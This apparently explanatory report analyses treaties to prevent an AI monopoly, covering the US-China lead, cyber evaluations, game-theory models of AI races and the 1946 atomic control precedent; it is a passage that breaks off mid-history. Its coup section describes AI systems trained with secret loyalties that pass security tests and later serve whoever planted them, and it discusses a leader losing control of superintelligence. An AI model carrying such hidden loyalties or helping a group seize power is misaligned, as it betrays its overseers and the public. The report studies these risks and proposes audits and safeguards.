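# Treaties to Prevent an AI Monopoly: Precedents, Proposals and the Conditions for Agreement

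## What an AI monopoly would be and why it is feared

An AI monopoly is sole control of the most capable artificial intelligence by one state, one company, one small group or one joint project. Nobody holds one in December 2026. Several American companies lead with systems of similar capability, and Chinese developers are some months behind. The fear is about the systems these developers hope to build next, which would match and then exceed human ability in every area. Anyone who alone controlled such systems might be able to dominate everyone else. Governments have had comparable fears about atomic weapons, satellites and the deep seabed, and they responded sometimes by making treaties and sometimes by racing each other.

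### Terms and tools

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. Some definitions differ. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, requires AGI to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. Years could pass between "most" and "essentially all", which is a problem for any treaty whose duties begin when someone reaches AGI. Forethought would have an expert committee decide, if necessary, whether AGI has been reached. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

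Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI. Most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres, so governments can count and withhold it far more easily than ideas. AI is also a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A model that finds a flaw in a web browser helps intruders exploit it as much as it helps the browser's maker repair it. The leader is the state that holds a technology or is closest to it, and outsiders are the states without it. Hoarding means that a leader keeps the capability and its benefits to itself to have power over outsiders.

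Treaties have a few tools for dealing with this. A ban forbids an activity, such as training any system above a stated level of ability. A cap allows the activity up to a limit. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) discusses a cap on training compute that is raised in steps. Inspection lets the parties examine each other's sites and records, either directly or through an agency working for them. Shared ownership gives several states shares and votes in the body that holds the technology. Guaranteed access leaves control with the holder but gives others a right to use the product on fixed terms.

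### Who might hold it

A state monopoly would arise if one government ran the only frontier AI project or took over the companies that did. Foreign governments have most reason to fear this kind, since the same government would control both the technology and an army. A company with a monopoly would be more vulnerable, because its government could regulate, tax or seize it, and the monopoly might last only as long as that government allowed it.

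A small group could hold a monopoly without most of its compatriots noticing. The group might be a president and a few security officials, or the executives who decide which instructions a company's systems follow. The technology would still formally belong to the nation or the shareholders. In a joint international project, several governments would control the only frontier programme and could check one another, but a state left outside might see little difference between a coalition's monopoly and a single rival's.

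These differences matter because treaties bind states. A treaty can constrain a company only through the government of the country where the company operates. It can constrain a clique inside a government only by requiring arrangements that make a takeover hard, such as several keys held by several parties. One form of monopoly can also turn into another, as when a government nationalises a company or a faction captures the government.

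### From a lead to lasting power

Many firms and states have led in a technology for a while and gained little more than money from it. People who fear an AI monopoly think a lead in AI could turn into domination through particular mechanisms, and the one that drives the others is AI that does AI research.

Human researchers are scarce and need years of training. A developer whose AI can do their work can run as many copies as its chips allow, and each improvement that the copies find makes the next generation better at finding more. If this process runs away, it is called an intelligence explosion. Forethought considers a case in which algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient within a year, so the same result takes a hundred-thousandth of the compute. The faster efficiency grows, the further behind a given delay leaves a rival. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, a rival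 *m* months behind has algorithms that are less efficient by a factor of *g* to the power *m*/12. For a delay of seven months, that factor is about two if efficiency triples each year and about 800 if it grows 100,000-fold.

In that example, the rival stays seven months behind, and if it follows the same path it reaches everything the leader reached. So the feedback gives the leader lasting power only if it can do something in those months that the rival cannot undo, or if it can stop the rival from following. There are also reasons to doubt the explosion. Experiments use compute and take time, a million extra researchers do not make a chip run faster, and the easy improvements may run out.

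A leader might use its months ahead to win a military advantage, most likely starting with cyberattacks because software needs no factories. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They gave models 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The strongest American models built attacks that could run arbitrary code for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3, the newest model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, built none. In a simulated break-in of 32 steps, the strongest American models completed 28.5 steps on average and Kimi K3 completed 17. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these scores overstate how well the models would do against a defended one. Still, a lead that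 looks modest on a general scale of capability can determine whether an attacker is able to take over a machine.

Larger military claims are harder to support. To dominate its rivals, the leader would have to neutralise their nuclear weapons, by finding submarines at sea or shooting down nearly every missile, and trust a system it had never used in war. Drones and interceptors need factories, which rivals can see being built, and those rivals might act first. Forethought lists cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war among the threats that other countries could make against a United States building AGI alone. An approaching monopoly could therefore be dangerous even if the leader never meant to attack anyone.

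Economic dependence is slower and needs no weapons. Once other countries run their banks, hospitals and factories on a leader's systems, the leader can raise the price or cut them off. The clearest recent statement of this fear comes from the United States, even though it leads in AI. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warns that American firms are coming to rely on cheap Chinese models. The report cites researchers at a Chinese state academy who write of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". It adds that some large users must already negotiate separate terms under new licences, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

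Habit and price, then, can keep a customer with the second-best supplier. The supplier's hold on that customer depends on how it delivers the model. Most of the Chinese models in question are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and anyone can download and keep them. The supplier can withhold the next version but cannot switch off the ones already downloaded. A customer who uses a closed model through the supplier's data centre can lose access overnight. While a second supplier exists, the threat to withhold a model is weak in either case. Under a monopoly of AGI there would be no second supplier, and a country that lost access would lose much of its workforce at once.

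### Seizing power at home

The remaining route does not require a foreign victim. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe it in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), starting from the fact that all rulers so far have needed other people. A general planning a coup needs officers to pass on the orders and soldiers to carry them out. A president who wants to ignore an election needs police, clerks and tax collectors. Rulers hold back because they know that any of these people may refuse, warn someone or fail to turn up. AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this limit.

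Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways AI could make a coup possible. A head of state could openly replace staff with AI systems that answer only to the head of state, giving efficiency as the reason. The people who build AI systems could train secret loyalties into them. For example, military robots might pass every security test, enter service, and later act for whoever planted the loyalty. Or a few insiders could keep the strongest systems for themselves and use them for weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, gathering power until they could stage a coup. They think that a very small group, perhaps one person, could succeed, and that even established democracies are at risk.

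The argument rests on reasoning and the history of coups, since nobody has tried a coup using AI. For one to succeed, armed forces would have to hand real weapons to AI with no human able to stop it, the systems would have to obey reliably, and auditors would have to miss any planted loyalty. A careful state could prevent each of these. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose banning such uses, auditing systems for hidden loyalties, giving several parties access to the best systems, and buying AI for critical functions from several independent suppliers. A monopoly would make the last safeguard impossible, because every ministry and army unit would run on the same developer's systems and a single hidden loyalty would be in all of them.

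Some of the people building AI saw the problem eight years earlier. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, but by 2017 its founders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for compute, and they negotiated over a for-profit company. Elon Musk, the co-founder who was to fund it, wanted to own a majority of the shares and be chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly as a board of perhaps sixteen people filled up. On 20 September 2017 two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, replied that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

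Musk had said that he did not want to control the final AGI. Sutskever and Brockman answered that, whatever he intended now, he might keep control once the company made real progress. He had also told them that they were protected because they could leave. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter more than any individual in it. This is the argument about soldiers and officials, applied to engineers. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough, and early in 2018 he left.

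OpenAI (2024) published these emails while Musk was suing it, and chose which ones to show. The central passage is not in doubt, because ABC News, in *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, also quotes it from emails disclosed in the court case. Musk, too, feared that someone else would control AGI alone. In 2016 he wrote that he dreaded a victory for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", as Transformer reports in *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

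In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to avoid uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power", but leaves itself to judge what is undue. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), by OpenAI's chief executive, restates the commitment and describes two futures, one in which a handful of companies control superintelligence and one in which people hold it "in a decentralized way". But the charter also promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it, for instance when the project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Developers who kept such a promise would end the race by creating a monopoly. *Our principles* does not repeat the promise to stop competing.

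### The case for a temporary monopoly

The clause reflects a serious argument. Developers in a close race have reason to cut testing short, since a careful developer may lose to a careless one. How strong this incentive is depends on what each expects of the other. A developer with no close rival can stop when a system behaves strangely, find out why, and start again. Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be "hugely valuable" during an intelligence explosion, when mistakes would come fastest.

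A sole developer could also prioritise medical research or defences against cyberattack over weapons, and refuse some uses altogether, without fear of losing business to a competitor. Governments that pooled their money and chips might build a longer lead than any of them could alone, which would give them more time.

A single project would also make it easier to limit the spread of dangerous models, because it would have one set of weights to guard, while five competing companies would have five. Once weights are public, no one can recall them. The House committee reports that a user can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, an article in The Decoder, quotes the British institute's warning that the growing cyber abilities of open models pose "a persistent and irreversible risk of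 misuse". If a later model could help an amateur make a pathogen, there would be an even stronger case for having few copies, held by few organisations.

Forethought accepts all this provided that no single country ends up controlling superintelligence. It therefore prefers a project under several governments to an American government project, to regulated private companies and to a scheme led by the United Nations. It calls this view tentative and lists drawbacks. Compared with private competition, a single project could lead to abuse of power and less innovation. Compared with an American project, a multinational one would be more bureaucratic and might waste its lead, and having more participants would make secrets harder to keep. It would also be less likely than a United Nations scheme to include China, whose absence could cause the race or conflict that the project was meant to prevent.

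The weak point of a temporary monopoly is that it might not end. It allows time for safety only if its holder uses the lead to be cautious, and it ends only if the holder gives it up or someone can force the holder to. A longer lead makes the pause more useful but leaves everyone else less able to end the monopoly. To outsiders, a plan for a benevolent monopoly also looks much like a plan for a malign one, which gives them a reason to speed up their own work or steal the leader's.

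Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want several parties to have the best systems, which conflicts with the argument for monopoly that there should be few copies. Letting outsiders use a system without possessing its weights would resolve part of this conflict. They would then depend on the holder's promise to keep serving them, and a treaty would have to make that promise credible.

### How long a lead lasts

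People who fear a monopoly and people who hope for a useful one both assume a lead that lasts long enough to matter. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, using a figure from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one scale of capability. On that scale, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have matched them seven months later on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

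Those data stop in December 2025, and estimates of the gap from 2026 vary widely. In the spring, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, and put it about eight months behind. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat the best American models at building the visible parts of websites. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, said that China had caught up. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*, put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks, the shortest estimate. But Kimi K3 was far behind in the cyber results that the British and American testers published within days of its release.

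By September the talk of parity had faded. Volz and Metz (2026), in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*, report that Western experts generally put the American lead at around six months. At the end of November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, wrote that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A week earlier the House committee had argued the opposite, finding that in critical areas the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds". Its main example is a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. In September an American developer reported that this model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American system that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee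 wants Congress to act against Chinese models, and the developer competes with them, so neither is neutral. Even so, five months is a short time for this level of capability to go from seeming too dangerous to release to being free to download.

Some analysts measure the gap between US and Chinese AI in test scores. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state newspaper China Daily, puts it at around 3% in October. These percentages don't show how many months apart the two countries are. When the best models score close to full marks on a test, the gap on that test shrinks whether or not the weaker side is catching up.

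Six to nine months is a fair summary of the United States' lead over China in general AI ability at the end of 2026, though the lead is smaller in some kinds of coding. No single company holds this lead. At the end of 2025, the best models of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic scored about 154, 152 and 150 on Epoch AI's scale, with overlapping margins of error, while the best Chinese models scored about 145. Open-weight models also follow closely. The best of them have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

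These figures describe leading developers that sell access to their models. Anyone can buy that access and use it to study and distil a model, and the House committee says that Chinese developers did so on a large scale through fake accounts. If a leader kept its models to itself, rivals would have to steal the weights or rediscover the methods. Published comparisons cover released models, so they would not show how far ahead it was. The gaps measured so far probably understate the lead that a determined monopolist could achieve.

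Compute is the other reason not to read too much into the seven-month figure. Volz and Metz call chips the one "undeniable advantage" of the United States. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China about 15%. That five-to-one ratio is only a rough guide to late 2026, because their data covered just 10–20% of the total and both countries have built a great deal since. The gap was wider for the largest single training runs. In Epoch AI's data to the end of 2025, the largest American run, xAI's Grok 4, used about 33 times as much compute as the largest Chinese one, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, though Epoch marks both estimates as speculative.

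An outsider that obtained the chips could close some of this gap quickly. Finke notes that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. Without the chips, Chinese developers have relied on efficient methods and on what they could learn from American models, and from 2023 to 2025 they trailed by only seven months on average. That approach may not work once AI does the research, because a developer's chips would then limit how many AI researchers it could run. A fivefold advantage in compute would mean roughly five times as many researchers.

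## When fear of a monopoly makes restraint pay

A state that trails by six to nine months can try to catch up or ask for a treaty, and the leading state can keep going or agree to stop. Each side's choice depends on what the other is likely to do, so the problem belongs to game theory, the mathematics of strategic decisions.

### Two games that look alike

Suppose that two states can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the state choosing the row, and the second is the payoff to the other state. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone pays best:

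| | Other state holds back | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **Race** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

A state does better by racing whether the other holds back (12 instead of 10) or races too (1 instead of 0). So both race and get 1 each, although both would get 10 if they held back. A bare promise to hold back is useless, because each side would gain by breaking it.

In a trust dilemma, only the reward for racing alone is different:

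| | Other state holds back | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Race** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each state now prefers to do whatever it expects the other to do, whether that is to show restraint or to race. Mutual restraint and a race are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side can gain by changing course alone. The game is also known as a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Boris Babic and Brian Wong argue in Fortune (2026) that competition over AI is more like a stag hunt than a race.

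The payoffs in the second table come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), with the 0 and the 2 swapped because the printed table contradicts the paper's description of the game. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will hold back too. If *q* is that chance, holding back is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so the two are equal at *q* = 1/9. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could sustain a treaty even if they were far from perfect.

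That conclusion depends heavily on what happens to a state that holds back alone. If it would be conquered, and we score that outcome at −20 instead of 0, it needs to be about 72% sure that the other side will hold back too. People who fear an AI monopoly believe that losing would be that bad, so they should want good inspections. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint under any pact is rational only if each side is sure enough that the other is also constrained. Wagman thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide that confidence without either government trusting the other.

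### Racing to the precipice

Formal work on AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, each developer has a given ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a developer down, so the one with the highest ability minus safety wins. A developer's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and something in between if a rival wins safely, depending on how hostile the developers are to each other.

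A race to build AI is less dangerous when the loser has less to fear from the winner's monopoly. Suppose one of two developers is ahead by 0.3, both know it, and losing is as bad as a disaster. If the leader chooses a safety level above 0.3, the other can cut its own safety and overtake. The leader therefore chooses no more than 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If a safe loss is worth half as much as a win, the other developer has less reason to cut safety, so the leader can choose 0.6 without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If the two are exactly level, neither can choose any safety without falling behind.

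Danger also rises with the number of developers and, more surprisingly, with how much they know about each other's ability. A developer has more to gain from cutting corners when it knows its rival is equally capable than when it is unsure. But in the model, developers cannot agree to stop, and a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Later models reach different results partly because they drop one or both of these assumptions.

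### The argument that a race defeats itself

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman respond by granting two assumptions behind that proposal. The first is that whichever state gets superintelligence first would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. If the advantage came gradually, other states could keep up, and there would be little reason to race. The second is that governments understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first. They argue that anyone who accepts both assumptions must also accept three dangers.

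The first risk is war, because a nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent to a rival's AI project has a strong reason to attack the project before it is finished, perhaps in a limited way that it hopes will not escalate. The leader could avoid this if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, but then they would not be racing either. It could try to keep the project secret, but that is hard when the work needs enormous data centres. Rivals might also hold off because they expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Good security does not solve the problem, because rivals have more reason to attack if they cannot steal the leader's work. With weak security, they could steal it and eliminate the lead.

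The leader might also lose control of what it built. An AI that could defeat any army would be just as dangerous to its maker. A lead that nobody could match also implies extremely fast progress, which would leave little time to work out how to control the system. The third danger is the kind of coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, which could end democracy in the country that won the race.

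Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. Their three dangers make racing less attractive, but they do not show that restraint is better. In one of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China builds it, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival would then build superintelligence. A treaty could change that decision by lowering the 20%, provided that the United States could verify China's compliance.

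The case for restraint is harder to make to a leader who prefers to win. The assumption that states want only to survive excludes such leaders, but Katzke and Futerman quote people who want more than survival. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hoped that democracies would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and make it last. For a government that values dominance in itself, racing alone may be worth 12 rather than 2, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

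The argument for restraint returned in November 2026, when *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argued that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In a trust dilemma, restraint is rational only for a state that expects the other to hold back. The sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), is relevant to this expectation because it argues that governments can limit frontier development in ways that others can verify and independent auditors can check.

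### What a deal is worth to each side

Both payoff tables treat the two states as equals. The following example distinguishes the leader from the outsider. It is illustrative, since nobody has measured any of the quantities in it.

Let a deal be worth 1 to each state. Winning the race is worth *W*, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. The chance that the race ends in catastrophe is *d*, and *p* is a state's chance of winning if it does not. Racing is then worth (1 − *d*)*pW* on average, and a state joins the deal if

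1 > (1 − *d*)*pW*.

If there is no risk of catastrophe, a leader with *p* = 0.8 and a monopoly worth *W* = 1.5 values racing at 1.2, so it refuses the treaty. It joins only if the risk of catastrophe, *d*, is above one-sixth. An outsider with *p* = 0.2 values racing at 0.3 at most, so it always joins.

A more valuable monopoly makes the leader harder to persuade. If losing is still worth 0, it makes outsiders harder to persuade too, because the bigger prize also tempts them. At *W* = 6, even a one-in-five chance of winning is worth more than the deal unless *d* is above 17%. Outsiders become keener on a deal if losing gets worse as the monopoly gets stronger, which seems likely when the winner could dominate the loser. The table shows how large *d* must be before each state joins, first with losing and catastrophe worth 0 and then with both worth −*W*.

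| Value of winning (*W*) | Leader, losing = 0 | Outsider, losing = 0 | Leader, losing = −*W* | Outsider, losing = −*W* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | above 17% | always joins | always joins | always joins |
| 3 | above 58% | always joins | above 17% | always joins |
| 6 | above 79% | above 17% | above 27% | always joins |

When losing is as bad as winning is good, higher stakes make a deal more attractive to a state whose chance of winning without a catastrophe is below one half, and less attractive to a state whose chance is above one half.

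The leader may therefore join for any of three reasons. First, it may doubt that it will win. If *W* is 1.5 and losing is worth 0, it joins once *p* falls below two-thirds, even if there is no risk of catastrophe. Second, it may fear catastrophe. Third, the outsiders may offer it concessions, such as extra votes in a joint project. In the original example, the leader needs slightly more than 0.2 on top of its share of 1. The outsider gains at least 0.7 from the deal, so it would still benefit after conceding that much. But if *W* is above 2 and there is no risk of catastrophe, the race is worth more to the two states together than the deal is, so no concession can make both prefer the deal.

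### Whether a worse catastrophe deters anyone

In this example, a greater risk of catastrophe always favours the deal. Two recent models disagree about whether that holds in a real race.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest if losing control would do enough harm. In their model, two states choose once between racing and pausing. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers, while a state that pauses and wins has no chance of causing one. They measure the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the benefit of a safe win and, unlike the 2016 model, allow that multiple to exceed 1.

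For two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about how ability translates into victory, their formulas predict that both states race if the harm from a catastrophe is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, the states are in a trust dilemma. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. A smaller prize or a less predictable race makes a pause easier to keep. The lower threshold drops to about 0.8 if the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, and it drops by about as much if the uncertainty doubles.

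Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments give increasing weight to the harm a catastrophe would do. They cite open letters, American polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks, and the creation of national safety institutes. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which his successor revoked. This is evidence of concern, but it does not show that any government thinks the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the benefit of winning. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it can be built safely.

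Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite result: once a race is under way, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to deploy AGI first. Let *V* be the prize, *I* the cost of building the system, π the probability that it is safe, and *S* the share of the prize that goes to the loser. If the system is unsafe, both sides suffer the same loss *D*. The two payoffs are

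leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

A state goes first if it does better by leading than by following. The term with *D* is the same in both lines, so it cancels.

Suppose that building AGI costs 1, the chance that it is safe is 80%, and the loser gets nothing. Each side then prefers leading to following if the prize is worth more than 1.25, whether a catastrophe would cause a loss of 20 or 100. But leading is better than nobody deploying AGI only if the prize is worth more than 6.25 in the milder case, or 26.25 in the worse one. If the prize is between 1.25 and that higher threshold, both sides race although each expects to be worse off than if nobody had deployed AGI. Tan calls this range the suicide region, and a worse catastrophe makes it larger.

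Fear can even speed up the race. If a developer thinks its own system is 10 percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 units, going first reduces its expected loss by 10, which gives it a further reason to race. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, each of whom has presented their own company as the safer developer.

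The two models reach different conclusions because they give a state different alternatives to racing. Tan assumes that if one side waits, the other will deploy a system with the same chance of disaster, so waiting makes nobody safer. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the rival may pause too, and a state that pauses removes the risk from its own system. Tan draws the same contrast with a model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND, a research organisation. In that model, states choose before the race begins, and cooperation is stable if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of moving first. Fear of catastrophe could therefore help bring about an early treaty but still fail to stop a government that believes its rival is about to deploy. Tan places the United States and China in the suicide region already, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

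### Rivals that can respond

In a real race, a state can slow down, see what its rival does and speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI, while knowledge of how to make it safe advances at a fixed, slower rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of what is safe, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, but no level of capability lets either firm win for good.

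When the risk is low, firms only race, because the extra growth is worth the danger. At an intermediate level, racing and "pacing" (developing no faster than safety allows) are both stable, so firms face a trust dilemma over time. When the risk is high, racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In one of their examples, safety advances at half of top speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. The firms only race if the risk of disaster, averaged over a long race, is below 0.5 per unit of time, and they only pace if it is above 1. Faster safety progress and more patient firms favour pacing.

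Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. A state would lose far more than profits in a disaster, which should make pacing easier. But a government that expects the winner to dominate permanently believes the race has an end, and near that end its situation looks more like the one Tan describes.

The models also differ on whether rivals should know how far along the other is. In the 2016 model such knowledge is dangerous, because developers can use it only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Fudenberg and Koh instead find secrecy dangerous, because a firm that can hide its progress for some time can build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing then survives only if the delay is short. Knowing a rival's progress helps when each side can respond to cheating by speeding up. In Tan's model, reliable monitoring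 calms a race while everyone is far from AGI, but near the end a laggard may learn from it that it is about to lose and so deploy something unsafe.

### What restraint leaves the loser

The pause in the model of Roussel and colleagues would not prevent a monopoly. Both states take full safety precautions, but one of them still wins, and the leader remains the favourite. The laggard therefore has more reason to refuse. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning, it is willing to pause alongside its rival however mild the catastrophe would be, while the laggard agrees only if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 3.6. A treaty that merely freezes the present order therefore has to win over the laggards. In the worked example above, the leader held out because the deal gave everyone the same, so a treaty that shares the benefits equally has to win over the leader.

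An essay in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, since both powers would then get transformative AI at about the same time and keep the present balance. But Roussel and colleagues think the temptation to sprint is greatest when rivals are closely matched. Their formulas support both claims. Between equals, a joint pause is stable once the loss from a catastrophe reaches 1.6, compared with 3.6 when the leader has that 88% chance. But a joint race also remains stable until the loss reaches 8.9, compared with only 1.4 in the unequal case. Near-equals can therefore reach a truce more easily, but they depend more on trusting each other to keep it.

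In Tan's model, the remedy is to share the prize. If the loser gets half, nobody gains by being first, so nobody rushes. With a building cost of 1, an 80% chance of safety and a catastrophe costing 20, the loser's share must be at least 44% to close the suicide region, and this minimum gets closer to half as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan also considers making developers deposit money that they forfeit if they deploy a system without a safety certificate. To work fully, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of global ruin, which Tan admits nobody could pay. A smaller deposit would help somewhat, although a state that expected to dominate the world might be willing to forfeit it.

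But if the winner could overpower everyone, as the model assumes, nothing would force it to keep its promise to share 44%. The loser's share has to be secure before anyone wins, for instance through joint ownership of the project.

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, objects that all of Tan's remedies need an authority with power over the racers, and that none exists. Kapelko instead proposes a voluntary broker that would arrange deals in which developers share chips or data, charge a fee on each deal and spend the money on safety research. As AI became safer, the prize needed to justify deployment would fall until the suicide region closed. Kapelko shows that this fails if too much of the research also makes AI more capable, because the broker would then be paying to speed up the race. Even if the scheme worked, it would make the race safer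 without giving the loser a larger share.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would hold back even without a treaty. Rivals would sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence before it could succeed, they argued, and no state would try because it would know this. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In the worked example, such a threat lowers the leader's *p*, and a leader that doubts it can win is more willing to make a deal.

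An important weakness in the comparison with nuclear weapons is that a state could not retaliate against a superintelligence that had already disarmed it. A nuclear power can wait because it can retaliate after an attack, and Tan shows that when retaliation is possible, a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. A state facing a superintelligence would have to act beforehand, on a guess about how close its rival was. Unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable, a training run that will produce superintelligence may look much like one that will not. The state could start a war over an ordinary commercial project if it acted too early, and would achieve nothing if it acted too late.

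Sabotage might also delay the leader only briefly. The leader would keep its researchers and methods, and Finke's figure of four months for the fastest-built frontier data centre suggests that it might soon replace lost hardware. The threat of sabotage also gives the leader a reason to hide and protect its work, which makes that work harder for others to judge. Most countries could not carry out sabotage themselves and would have to rely on a great power whose interests might differ from theirs.

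The most serious criticism of MAIM is that it risks escalation. Katzke and Futerman count a pre-emptive attack among the dangers of racing, because the attacker may wrongly believe that it can keep the conflict limited. MAIM relies on the threat of such an attack to deter the leader. If rivals are willing enough to attack for the threat to be credible, one misjudgement on either side could lead to a war between nuclear powers.

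A leader could instead try to remove the reason for an attack. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that rivals who believe American AI threatens them may take extreme preventive action, even if that AI could never give the United States the dominance they fear. They suggest that the United States could make itself safer by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries. Rivals would want the leader to give up something it could not quickly take back, because it could abandon a statement of good intentions as soon as it had the advantage.

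## When the monopolist offers to give it up: the atomic bomb, 1944 to 1949

In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up and place its bomb plants and uranium under a United Nations agency if every other country accepted the same control. By early 1947 the talks had effectively failed, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the episode for lessons about AI because it is a rare case in which influential people in a monopolist's government seriously considered ending the monopoly.

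### A lead of four years or twenty

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr was among the first to press for international control. He met British Prime Minister Winston Churchill in May 1944 and President Franklin Roosevelt in August, about a year before the first test. Bohr wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union, then an ally, about the bomb project and to start negotiating. In his memorandum to Roosevelt, he warned of an arms race and called for a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but he did not explain how anyone would check compliance.

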